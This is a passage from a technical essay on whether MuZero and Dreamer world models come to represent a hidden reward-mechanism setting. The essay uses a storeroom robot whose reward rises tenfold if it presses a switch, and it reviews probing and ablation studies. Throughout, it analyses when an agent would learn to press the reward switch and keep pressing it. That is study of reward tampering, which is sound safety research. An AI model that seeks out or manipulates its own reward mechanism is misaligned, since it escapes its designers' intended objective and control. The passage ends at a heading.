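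Matching the true value under a single policy constrains a model only weakly. Suppose the behaviour policy presses the switch on a random 1% of steps and delivers on the rest. Its true value from a dark start is about 17.3. A model in which pressing does nothing gives 9.9, so it fails. But a faulty model in which the lamp lights by itself on 1% of steps, whatever the robot does, gives exactly the right value, 17.3, because under this policy the lamp lights equally often in both cases. In that model, delivering from the start is worth 17.4 and pressing first is worth 16.4, so a planner would still ignore the switch.

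MuZero's actual loss would penalise this faulty model. Training unrolls g along the recorded actions and compares its forecast after each press with the rewards that followed. The earlier paper by Grimm and colleagues describes MuZero as covering many functions and many sequences of actions sampled from the agent's policy, and suggests that this breadth may explain its strong performance. The loss therefore constrains the model more than the single-policy bound alone would show, but only for actions that the agent took.

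The behaviour policy also changes as the agent learns, and old experience eventually drops out of the replay buffer. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that purely value-based training does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy has drifted from the one it was trained on. As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored some of MuZero's past policies with their value functions and added a loss for them. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount. The added loss trains the model on a wider set of policies, but only includes those the agent has already had.

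### When θ never changes

How these results apply to the reward mechanism depends on which values θ took in the training data. If θ was always 1, the reward head can treat it as a constant, and the loss is the same whether or not the model stores the lamp's brightness. The loss also provides no information about what a setting of 10 would do, so even a model that happened to store the brightness would not be trained to predict more reward when the lamp was lit.

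### When θ varies and the lamp shows it

Suppose next that a supervisor sets θ to 1 or 10 before each episode, equally often, and that the robot in the training data never presses the switch, perhaps because it couldn't reach it. A model that ignores the lamp can do no better than predict 5.5 per box, which gives a squared error of 4.5² = 20.25 on every delivery. Using the lamp can reduce this error to zero, so the loss favors a latent state that stores whether the lamp is lit. Since no new observations enter during the unroll, g must also preserve this information through all five imagined steps. A well-trained model should therefore pass the setting test, including its stricter version.

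The same data contain no presses. Farquhar and colleagues note that MuZero's search considers many imagined actions, but its loss updates only the latent states that correspond to real states the agent reached. The output of g for "press" in the dark state therefore depends on how the network generalises from other actions. It might resemble the dark latent state, giving a forecast of 9, as in the model without θ, or the lit one, giving a forecast of 90 by accident.

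If the robot later acts with this model and keeps learning, a forecast that overrates pressing may lead it to press, and the resulting rewards will correct the error. A forecast that underrates pressing can stay wrong, because the robot has no reason to try it.

The search makes an accidental discovery less likely. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the tree, because the policy output soon learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in the data. This includes actions the robot could take but never did. If the policy gives an untried press a probability of 1%, the search gives it a bonus of only about 0.09 after 50 simulations, on a scale where average returns run from 0 to 1. The search may therefore never simulate the press, even if g would have predicted a high reward.

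Extra computation on the same data doesn't supply the missing information. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, repeats the search on old experience with the newest networks to get better targets, but the recorded actions stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues propose a different addition, which trains the model and the value function to be consistent with each other along imagined action sequences. This improved learning on Atari games, Go and the puzzle game Sokoban. The imagined sequences could include a press, but a model in which pressing does nothing is perfectly consistent with a value function that is 10 before and after the press. Training for consistency therefore adds no information about the real switch, and Farquhar and colleagues stress that the model still has to learn from real experience.

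### When θ varies and nothing shows it

If the lamp is broken, the latent state can't differ between the settings, and the best forecast under squared error is again 5.5 per box. MuZero's Atari version gives a slightly different number because of how it encodes rewards. It compresses each reward x (for positive x, to √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x) and represents the result as probabilities over whole numbers. It then forecasts the reward by averaging over those probabilities and reversing the compression. With rewards of 1 and 10 equally likely, this comes to about 4.6. The probabilities would form two clusters, one for each payment, so the network's output would reflect that the reward is uncertain, but the search uses only the forecast.

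Whether a setting counts as hidden depends partly on how much history the network receives. In chess, for example, a player can claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a single position doesn't show how many such moves have gone by. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the representation network the last 8 board positions for Go and shogi, but the last 100 for chess so that it could predict draws correctly. They chose the longer history because they knew the rule. A designer who doesn't know that the reward depends on an old event wouldn't have this reason to provide enough history to include that event.

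Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can match the expected value of the next state even when the environment is random. If values vary continuously over a connected space of states, some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state. Suppose the robot is outside the storeroom and will see a working lamp when it enters. Delivering forever will then be worth 10 or 100 with equal probability, and the model can predict a latent state worth 55, a value that no real setting of θ has. The model can't use that state to plan "press if the lamp turns out to be dark", because it contains only one outcome.

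Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's type of loss penalises a model for sampling its predictions, even from the correct distribution. In the same example, a model that merges the two settings and always predicts 55 has an expected squared error of 45² = 2,025. A model that correctly predicts 10 half the time and 100 half the time has twice that error, 4,050, because half its samples are wrong. Their corrected loss subtracts the variance among the model's own samples, which brings both figures to 2,025. In simulated humanoid control tasks, the correction clearly helped agents with a MuZero-style loss. The original MuZero has a deterministic model, so the problem affects only later variants, but both designs favour a model that averages over an unknown θ.

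### When the agent changes θ itself

If the robot sometimes presses the switch during training, the unrolls include rewards after pressing and rewards after waiting, which are what the switch test compares. A model that fits these data well will therefore pass the test, at least in familiar surroundings. If the rewards rise only after a delay longer than the five unrolled steps, the value term can still reflect the increase, because its target bootstraps from later value estimates.

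The result can be short-lived if the press leaves no visible trace, for example because the lamp is broken and the switch springs back. In the Atari set-up, the press stays in the representation network's input for 32 steps, during which the model can forecast 10 per box. After that, the input is the same as if nobody had pressed the switch, so the forecast has to fall to some average of 1 and 10, even though θ is still 10.

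MuZero normally collects its own data, and its exploration noise will eventually make it try a switch that takes one action to press. It is less likely to reach a switch at the end of a long series of unrewarded steps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires many correct moves before the player scores any points, MuZero's average score was 0, against 4,753 for human players. A robot that explores in the same way might never reach a switch in another room, and its model would then never have to include that switch.

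Learning to press can also remove the evidence that pressing matters, because a robot that presses at the start of every episode produces almost no new deliveries at the lower rate. In Atari, the replay buffer holds the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves each, or 25 million moves. Once the early experience has left the buffer, the loss no longer depends on what the model predicts for a robot that delivers without pressing. The network may keep that prediction, but further training can overwrite it without increasing the loss. The robot can keep pressing either way, because the policy output can preserve the habit. Trained MuZero agents played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which means acting on the policy output alone.

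### What the theory leaves open

Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it encoded the state of the board. A version trained to play well seemed to have a much worse model of the board. In an online discussion, one commenter took this as an example of a general rule that an agent trained on reward models the world only as far as reward requires. The commenter argued that, in the limit, agents trained on a simple game like Othello become value equivalent and drop everything else about the board. As an illustration, the commenter imagined a version of Othello with a "win" button that the player can press on the first turn. The best possible agent would learn to press the button and nothing about Othello. The commenter also pointed to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly by looking up stored answers and contain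 no recognisable concepts of chess.

Alex Turner questioned whether results about optimal solutions apply to the networks people train. Training usually stops well before an optimum, and many different sets of weights can produce the same optimal behaviour, some with a world model and some with rules of thumb. Turner considered it more relevant to ask which of these solutions training tends to produce from a given starting network. The commenter partly agreed, and expected most agents outside simple problems to stop short of full convergence and keep traces of earlier knowledge. For example, a large language model placed in a robot would probably keep most of what it had learned before, while a small, specialised network trained to copy that robot might not.

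Turner's reply fits the mathematics of value equivalence better than the general rule does. A class of value-equivalent models always contains the true model along with the sparse ones, and all of them give the same Bellman updates for the chosen policies and functions. The theory therefore shows what a model can leave out without changing those updates, but not what a trained network will leave out. The penalty on large weights in MuZero's loss slightly favours simpler solutions, but it doesn't target particular facts for removal. A latent state could retain the lamp's brightness throughout training with θ constant simply because the network's early layers pass on most of the image.

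The reply is weaker for MuZero in one respect, because MuZero has no earlier knowledge of switches or computers to retain. The robot with a language model starts with a rich model of the world and may keep it through training, while MuZero starts from random weights and learns its dynamics only from reward, value and policy targets. If MuZero's model predicts the effect of a press that never occurred in training, it has to do so by generalising.

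## What trained MuZero models have been found to contain

MuZero's loss allows its model to leave out most of the environment, but it doesn't determine what a particular trained network leaves out. Researchers have studied this by training MuZero agents and checking their models' forecasts against real rewards or trying to recover information from the latent states.

### Forecasts for actions the agent rarely takes

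In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (breaking bricks with a ball and paddle). To test a model, they started from a real state, chose a sequence of actions and added up the discounted rewards from the environment. They compared this sum with the rewards the model predicted for the same actions.

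In the storeroom, this measurement would be a switch test. With γ = 0.997, "press, then deliver" earns a discounted total of 9.97. A model without θ would predict about 1, an error of about 9.

For the policy that collected the training data, the errors were close to zero over short horizons. They grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was the number of steps unrolled in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

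He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three games, the error was larger for sequences the behaviour policy was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the policy became more predictable.

They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, including better ones. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

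Such errors would probably be largest for a switch that the robot has hardly ever pressed. If the robot presses on one step in 1,000, only about 0.5% of five-step unrolls include a press, so a model can be badly wrong about pressing and still have a low average loss. MuZero partly offsets this by replaying experience more often when its value prediction was poor. The experiments measured only the size of the error, so they don't show whether the model would predict too much or too little reward after a press.

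Because each model fitted the policy of its own stage best, a robot that always presses could likewise lose accuracy about delivering without pressing.

### Search without the policy's guidance

The model's errors about unlikely actions affect planning only if the search tries those actions, and MuZero's policy output normally steers the search away from them. To remove this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network's estimates with simulated play in the model, so the results would depend mainly on the model.

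Searching the learned model without the policy's guidance worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than searching the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Searching the learned model with the policy's guidance did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, guided search kept to action sequences for which the model's predictions were more accurate.

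Unguided search can fail even with an accurate model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which only one of ten actions leads forward and any other ends the chance of reward. With a perfect model, 1,000 random action sequences have a 63% chance of including the right one if it is three steps long, but only about one chance in ten million if it is ten steps long. In Breakout, losing guidance hurt search in the learned model no more than search in the true one. In Lunar Lander, it hurt search in the learned model more, which is better evidence of model error.

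Errors in the value network can also make planning fail. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action without using the policy. Performance collapsed even when they used the real simulator instead of the learned model. They suggest that the value network is less accurate for states reached by actions the policy rarely takes.

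If a storeroom robot never presses the switch, its behaviour reveals little about its model. The model may predict the wrong reward, the value network may misestimate the value of what follows, or the search may never have included that action. One has to test the model's predictions directly.

### Encoded and predicted latent states

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, plotted the latent states of agents trained on MountainCar. In this task, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. The agent observed the car's position and velocity, and in the main example its latent state had four dimensions, which the researchers reduced to three for plotting.

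The latent states preserved most of the layout of positions and velocities, although no part of the loss required this. The layout was strongly warped, with high-value states far from low-value ones even where their positions and velocities were similar. If the same happened in the storeroom, the dark and lit states would be far apart in the latent space despite differing by only a few pixels. MountainCar is a weaker test of whether MuZero discards irrelevant details, because both of its observed variables matter for reaching the goal.

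de Vries and colleagues also computed the latent states for a single run in two ways. They encoded each new observation, and they encoded only the first one and applied the dynamics network from there. The two series drifted apart, and the predicted states ended up in a different region of the latent space from the encoded ones. This happened repeatedly across their experiments.

The predicted states remained useful despite the drift. In another test, the agents saw the real state only once every several steps and relied on their models in between. All of them solved the task with gaps of up to ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. Adding a loss that pulled the predicted states towards the encoded ones reduced the drift. One agent trained this way solved the task with gaps of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from one training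 run per version.

With this drift, a probe for θ trained on encoded states might fail on predicted states because they store the same information in a different form. For a switch test, one would need to train the probe on predicted states too, or compare the reward forecasts directly.

### Decoding latent states into images

A decoder makes a latent state easier to read, but training one together with MuZero adds a reconstruction loss that the model must also minimize. Hamrick and colleagues measured how this loss affected performance in two puzzle-like games and three simulated control tasks. The agents' final performance stayed roughly the same, although early learning was faster in all but one task and the model became somewhat more accurate. Models trained to store different things can therefore reach similar scores.

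The result may differ when an agent faces unfamiliar scenes. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero on new levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Adding self-supervised losses, which include reconstruction, improved its performance on those levels.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder jointly with MuZero in five games. For the Atari games they also added a consistency loss, which aligns predicted latent states with encoded ones. They compared each agent's playing strength with that of a MuZero agent trained without a decoder:

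| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Go (9×9 board) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Elo is a rating based on game results, and a lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 125 of the 200 test games. The decoder helped slightly in the board games and had mixed effects in Atari.

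For positions like those late in training, the decoded boards showed the stones correctly. The Atari images had roughly the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. The decoded images were less accurate for positions from early in training, which the final agents no longer encountered. Some boards had blurry stones in the wrong places, and some Atari images lacked bricks, ghosts or the ball.

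Unrolling the model added further errors. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded observations contained some mistakes but stayed close to the real game even after long unrolls. In Atari, they stayed close for the five steps unrolled in training, then became much less accurate, especially for small moving objects.

In Gomoku, the search sometimes continued past the end of the game. The decoded boards became blurry there, but the predicted values still matched the game's result for about ten more steps.

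The latent state probably contained the ball's position even though the decoder didn't draw the ball. The agent scored about 359 points, which would be hard without tracking the ball, and its policy network receives only the latent state. The decoder probably missed the ball because a few wrong pixels barely affect a loss averaged over the whole image. Anand and colleagues added a penalty for the worst pixel to make their decoder less likely to miss such details. Similarly, the latent state might record whether the storeroom lamp was lit even if a decoder failed to draw the lamp.

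A correctly drawn object in the decoded image is also weak evidence of what plain MuZero stores. When the decoder is trained jointly with MuZero, its errors change the weights of the representation and dynamics networks, so the latent state comes to store whatever helps redraw the image. Plain MuZero, which is trained without a decoder, might store much less.

Guei and colleagues also tested the effect of the training losses in Breakout. They varied the weight of the decoder loss from 1 to 35 and trained with and without the consistency loss. The average scores ranged from 331 to 384 with no clear trend. The decoded images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or below and much better at 25 or above. Part of this improvement could come from a better-trained decoder. But the consistency loss also made the images much clearer, and it acts on the latent states, not the decoder.

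Researchers can check what plain MuZero's latent states retain by training the model, freezing its weights, and then training a separate decoder, whose errors can't change those states. Anand and colleagues used such a decoder to compare plain MuZero with a version trained with reconstruction. In the storeroom, a decoder like this could show whether the latent state records a visible lamp, but not whether the reward head uses that information.

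### Hidden variables that affect the outcome

No published study appears to have probed MuZero, or its successors EfficientZero and UniZero, for a mechanism setting. In the experiments described above, the rule that converts events into reward stayed fixed, so there was no setting θ to find. The successors would also be imperfect substitutes for plain MuZero, because EfficientZero adds a consistency loss and UniZero trains its model to predict the next latent state (*UniZero*, 2024).

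Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, recovered the positions of objects in Breakout and Pong from two other kinds of world model, IRIS and DIAMOND, and found that editing the models' internal states changed their predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed Dreamer and two other systems for physical positions and velocities. They found that agents could earn high rewards even when their models predicted future latent states poorly.

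Ms. Pacman provides indirect evidence about whether MuZero's learned model tracks a hidden variable that affects reward. The ghosts become edible for a limited time, during which catching one earns points instead of costing a life. Hamrick and colleagues gave the agent only the last four frames, which do not show when this period will end. Searching with the real simulator, which includes the timer, more than doubled the agent's score at 625 simulations per move. Extra search in the learned model produced no clear gain. The timer may explain part of the difference, but the simulator was also more accurate in other respects.

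The closest direct test uses the card game Skyjo, where players try to finish with a low total and many cards lie face down. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a standard MuZero agent and then fitted linear probes to its frozen latent states, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probes predicted the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an R² of 0.48. For the sum of the face-down cards, which affects the final score, R² was not above zero, so the probe did no better than guessing the average.

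Haile also trained a version to predict the winner and the final ranking, and gave it information about which player it was evaluating. R² rose to 0.08 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. *SkyNet* interprets this to mean that standard MuZero discards traces of hidden information that these extra predictions help preserve.

This conclusion may be too strong. An average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so the number of face-down cards gives a rough estimate of their sum. Standard MuZero's latent state contained that number, so the probe probably missed information that was there.

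A player can estimate a face-down card only from the cards already seen, but a robot that has watched someone press the storeroom switch can know θ exactly. A model that fails to recover hidden cards could therefore still track θ, provided its input included the press.

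## Dreamer: what learning to redraw the observation adds

Dreamer trains a decoder to redraw the whole observation from the latent state, so its loss, unlike MuZero's, also penalises leaving visible things out of that state. In the storeroom, Dreamer's model would probably learn to represent the boxes, the switch and the lamp, and perhaps the view through a window. But the decoder never has to redraw the reward computer, because it is outside the camera's view.

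### The recurrent state-space model

The first three versions of Dreamer share a design called the recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into two parts. The recurrent state, h, is a vector that carries memory from one step to the next. The stochastic state, z, is a random sample that adds information from the latest observation. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes six components of Dreamer 3. Here x is the observation, a is the action, and ~ marks a random sample.

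- The sequence model updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder combines the memory with the new observation: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
- The dynamics predictor guesses the stochastic state from the memory alone: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- The decoder redraws the observation: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
- The reward head predicts the reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
- The continuation head predicts whether the episode will go on: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

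The dynamics predictor makes imagination possible by replacing the encoder when there is no real observation. If the robot imagines pressing the switch, the sequence model takes the press as input and the dynamics predictor supplies a plausible z for a scene the camera hasn't seen. The decoder could turn the result into a picture, but the agent doesn't need the picture to act.

In Dreamer 1, z was made up of continuous numbers. Dreamer 2 uses 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so one sample of z can hold at most 160 bits. A 64×64 greyscale screen takes up 32,768 bits at 8 bits per pixel. Each z can therefore carry only a small part of what is new in an image, although h can accumulate more over time. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) found that the discrete variables did better than continuous ones on 42 of 55 Atari games and worse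 on 8.

### The terms of the loss

At each time step, Dreamer 3 minimises

L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first part trains the decoder and the two heads:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Each term falls as the network assigns more probability to the observation, reward or continuation that occurred. The other two parts connect the encoder and the dynamics predictor:

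L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for z is from the one the dynamics predictor gave before the observation arrived. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence can be close to zero when the image contains nothing unexpected, but it rises if the lamp lights up without warning, because the encoder can record the change only by departing from the prediction.

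The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that a quantity is treated as fixed during training. L_dyn therefore trains the dynamics predictor to predict the encoder's output, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce predictable states. Neither loss has any effect while the divergence is below 1 nat, so the encoder can record a little new information without penalty. Dreamer 2 has no such threshold and multiplies the KL term by 0.1 on Atari and by 1 on continuous-control tasks.

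### Learning from imagined rewards

To train the actor and critic, Dreamer starts from latent states in its stored experience and imagines what would follow. In Dreamer 2, each imagined trajectory lasts 15 steps. The actor picks the actions, the dynamics predictor supplies the states, and the reward head supplies the rewards. The training target for the critic is

Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ̂ₜ [(1 − λ) v(ẑₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

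where v is the critic's estimate, λ is 0.95, and γ̂ is a discount factor that falls when the model expects the episode to end. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate takes the place of all later rewards. The actor learns to make V large.

Over a full Atari run, Dreamer 2's actor learned from 468 billion imagined states, while the agent received 50 million real inputs. If the storeroom model includes the effect of the switch, an imagined trajectory with one press and 14 deliveries earns 140 before discounting, compared with 15 for delivering throughout. If the model omits the effect, the same trajectory earns 14, and the actor learns not to press.

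Dreamer 2's world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from it, so their errors don't change the latent state. The images, rewards and episode endings in real experience, together with the KL term, determine what the latent state stores.

### When the lamp is worth storing

Dreamer 2 scores its redrawn images with a Gaussian loss of unit variance. For one frame, this is half the sum of the squared errors, plus a constant:

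−ln p(x | h, z) = ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + constant

Suppose the lamp covers 2×2 pixels of a 64×64 colour image, or 12 of its 12,288 values, and each of the 12 is 1 higher when the lamp is lit. If the lamp is lit half the time and the latent state doesn't record whether it is lit, the decoder minimises its error by drawing it half lit. Each value is then wrong by 0.5, which adds ½ × 12 × 0.5² = 1.5 nats per frame to the reconstruction loss. Recording whether the lamp is lit takes one bit, which adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. Recording it therefore lowers the total loss even if the KL term has its full weight.

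Storing the lamp's state reduces the total loss more if the lamp rarely changes. Once h contains that state, the dynamics predictor can predict that the lamp will stay the same, so the lamp adds to the KL loss only when it changes. The image loss is lower in every frame. If the lamp stays the same throughout a 50-frame training sequence, storing its state lowers the image loss by 75 nats in total and adds 0.69 nats to the KL loss once.

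This calculation doesn't involve the reward. Representing an identical light on a coffee machine would reduce the reconstruction loss by just as much, and representing a larger moving object would reduce it more. Suppose the camera also sees branches swaying outside a window that fills 16×16 pixels, and the pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Drawing only the average view would add about 15 nats per frame to the loss, ten times as much as ignoring the lamp. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) gives this pressure to represent rich but irrelevant detail as a reason to build versions of Dreamer without a decoder.

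A small or faint lamp affects the loss much less. If it covers one pixel and its brightness changes by only 0.1, ignoring it adds ½ × 3 × 0.05², or about 0.004 nats, to the loss per frame. That comes to 0.19 nats over 50 frames, less than the 0.69 nats needed to record the bit. With a KL weight of 0.1, as on Atari, recording the bit would add only about 0.07 nats, so storing the state of a lamp that stayed the same for 20 frames would lower the total loss. The reduction would still be tiny compared with the loss from the rest of the image, so a model with limited capacity might never learn to store the lamp's state.

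The Atari game *Video Pinball* may be a real example. Dreamer 2 did worse there than the agents it was compared with, unlike in most other games, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that this is because the ball covers a single pixel in Dreamer 2's input. The problem isn't inevitable. Hafner and colleagues report an average score of 940,631 for Dreamer 3 in this game, against 775,304 for MuZero. Dreamer 3 differs from Dreamer 2 in many ways, so the score doesn't show which change helped.

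If the lamp indicates θ, storing it also lowers the reward loss. Dreamer 2's reward head uses the same Gaussian loss. If the latent state doesn't record θ, forecasting the average reward of 5.5 adds ½ × 4.5² = 10.1 nats to the loss per delivery, much more than omitting even the larger lamp adds to the image loss. Dreamer 3's reward head instead gives probabilities for a fixed set of reward values, and omitting θ adds about 0.69 nats per delivery. In either version, the reward loss could lead the model to store a lamp that has little effect on the image loss.

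### A lamp that never lights in training

If θ is 1 throughout training, the lamp is dark in every frame. The decoder can draw a dark lamp from its own weights, so the latent state doesn't need to represent the lamp. When the lamp first lights up, the encoder may not register the change, and the decoder may still draw the lamp dark.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a similar failure in its reproduction of Dreamer 4, a later version with a different architecture. Given a maze it has never seen, the model may redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from training. The quality of the redrawn images averaged 17.3 decibels on ten unseen tasks, compared with 38.3 on ten tasks from training. A gap of 21 decibels corresponds to a squared error more than 100 times as large.

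The result changes if a loose wire makes the lamp flicker while θ stays at 1. Dreamer's latent state will then probably record the lamp, while the reward head learns that a box is worth 1 whether the lamp is on or off. If someone then repairs the wire and presses the switch, the latent state will differ from the one before the press, so the model passes the basic setting test. It fails the stricter version because it still predicts 1 per box. But once the first rewards of 10 arrive, training only has to change how the reward head uses the lamp. A MuZero model that had discarded the lamp would also have to learn to store the lamp's state.

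### From the switch to the payment

Reconstruction can also make the switch test easier to pass, because Dreamer can learn the switch's effect in two parts, from separate episodes. It can learn from images that a press lights the lamp, even if no delivery follows, and from rewards what a box is worth with the lamp on or off. It can then predict in imagination that the lamp will be lit after a press and that the next box will earn a reward of 10. MuZero has no image loss to teach it separately that a press lights the lamp, but both agents still need some experience of pressing the switch.

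### Reward machinery that leaves no trace

When the lamp is broken, the decoder can reconstruct the observation without θ. Only the reward loss then favours storing θ in the latent state, and only if the agent's history contains some information about θ.

An earlier press of the switch is one such clue. Remembering it improves later reward predictions. Dreamer's recurrent state can in principle remember it for any number of steps, whereas MuZero's Atari input covers only the last 32 steps. But Dreamer 3 trains on stretches of 64 steps, so if the robot presses the switch and makes no delivery in the rest of the stretch, the reward loss gives no direct signal to remember the press.

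Without any clues, Dreamer 3 would predict a reward of exactly 5.5 per box because, unlike MuZero's Atari version, it averages rewards on their original scale.

Designers can also put a record of the reward mechanism's state into the observation. Hafner and colleagues did something close to this when they trained Dreamer 3 to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. The program that gave the rewards therefore had to record which items it had already rewarded. This record works like θ, because it determines whether obtaining a log gives a reward of 1 or 0.

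The agent received a 64×64 image, the number of each item it held, and the largest number of each item it had held since the episode began. The researchers included these maximums to show the agent which milestones it had reached. The decoder had to reconstruct them, and the reward head could use them to predict whether another log would bring a reward. A model that predicts these rewards well should pass something like both tests, because it must distinguish a first log from a second and predict that collecting the first means the second will bring no reward.

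Agents found diamonds in all ten training runs, but the researchers didn't test whether the latent state represents the program's record. Even a successful probe couldn't show whether the model represents that record or just the list, because the two normally agree.

### Stopping one training signal at a time

Dreamer's losses show what training favours, but not how much each loss shapes a trained model. To measure this in Dreamer 2, Hafner and colleagues stopped the gradients from one part of the loss before they reached the latent state. Gradients determine how training adjusts each weight. With the reward gradients stopped, the reward head still learned to predict reward, but its errors no longer changed what the latent state contained.

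Stopping the reward gradients improved the score on 15 Atari games, lowered it on 22 and left it within 5% on 18. Stopping the image gradients improved it on 3 games, lowered it on 51 and left it about the same on 1. The aggregate scores show the same pattern:

| Version of Dreamer 2 | Median, relative to a human player | Mean, relative to a human player | Mean, relative to the human record (capped at 1) |
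|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward gradients stopped | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The large fall in the middle column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few games in which the human player did badly, such as *Crazy Climber*, can dominate that mean. Removing a routine normalisation step from the networks lowered the mean by about the same amount, to 5.95, and also barely changed the other two measures.

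With its gradients stopped, the reward head is much like a probe. Its success suggests that, in most of these games, training on images had already put the information needed to predict reward into the latent state. Images provide this information more readily on Atari than in the storeroom with a broken lamp, because the events that score points are usually visible and many games display the score. In the storeroom, stopping the reward gradients would remove the only part of the loss that trains the model to remember a press.

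The poor scores without image gradients don't show that reward is too weak a signal to train a world model. MuZero succeeds without a decoder, but it also trains its model on value and policy targets. It also used 20 billion frames, compared with 200 million for Dreamer 2.

Hafner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Dreamer 3 on 14 tasks from different domains. They stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from both reward and value prediction. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction. They suggest this could let later versions learn from large amounts of video before seeing any reward.

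### Giving reward more weight

An image has thousands of values and a reward has one, so the image loss is usually much larger than the reward loss. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found it to be roughly 100 times larger in Dreamer 2. The paper argues that this imbalance harms learning when success depends on small objects, and tests this on three simulated robot tasks: pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw into a wall. Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 could make the agents learn much faster.

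To see why, they trained agents on the same fixed set of lever-pulling data with different reward weights. In one example, the default agent failed to lift the lever. Its model had learned a false correlation between the robot's movements and the lever's, and predicted the wrong rewards. With the reward weight at 100, the model correctly predicted whether the lever had moved. A model of the storeroom would make a similar error if it predicted that the switch goes down whenever the robot's arm comes near it. This error would barely raise the image loss, because the switch covers far fewer pixels than the arm.

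A larger reward weight also made it easier to recover the true state of the simulated objects from the latent state. But removing the image loss entirely gave worse and less consistent results. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two losses work best in balance, and they designed a method that adjusts the weights automatically. It minimises

Σᵢ [Lᵢ/σᵢ + ln(1 + σᵢ)]

where the sum covers the image, reward and dynamics losses and the method learns a scale σ for each. A small loss gets a small σ and therefore a large weight, 1/σ. For example, a reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of about 9.5, and an image loss of 1 would get a weight of about 0.6. The 1 inside the logarithm prevents the weight of a very small loss from becoming extreme.

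The method raised success rates or scores by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on a difficult assembly task where ordinary Dreamer 2 learned no useful behaviour. It made little difference on benchmarks with clean images and large, prominent objects. This fits the lamp calculation, in which the image loss alone is enough to preserve a bright lamp but may not be enough to preserve a faint one.

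The extra weight makes the model store visible details that predict reward under the rule used during training, but it adds no training incentive to represent a θ that never changes.

### Dreamer 4 and rewards added afterwards

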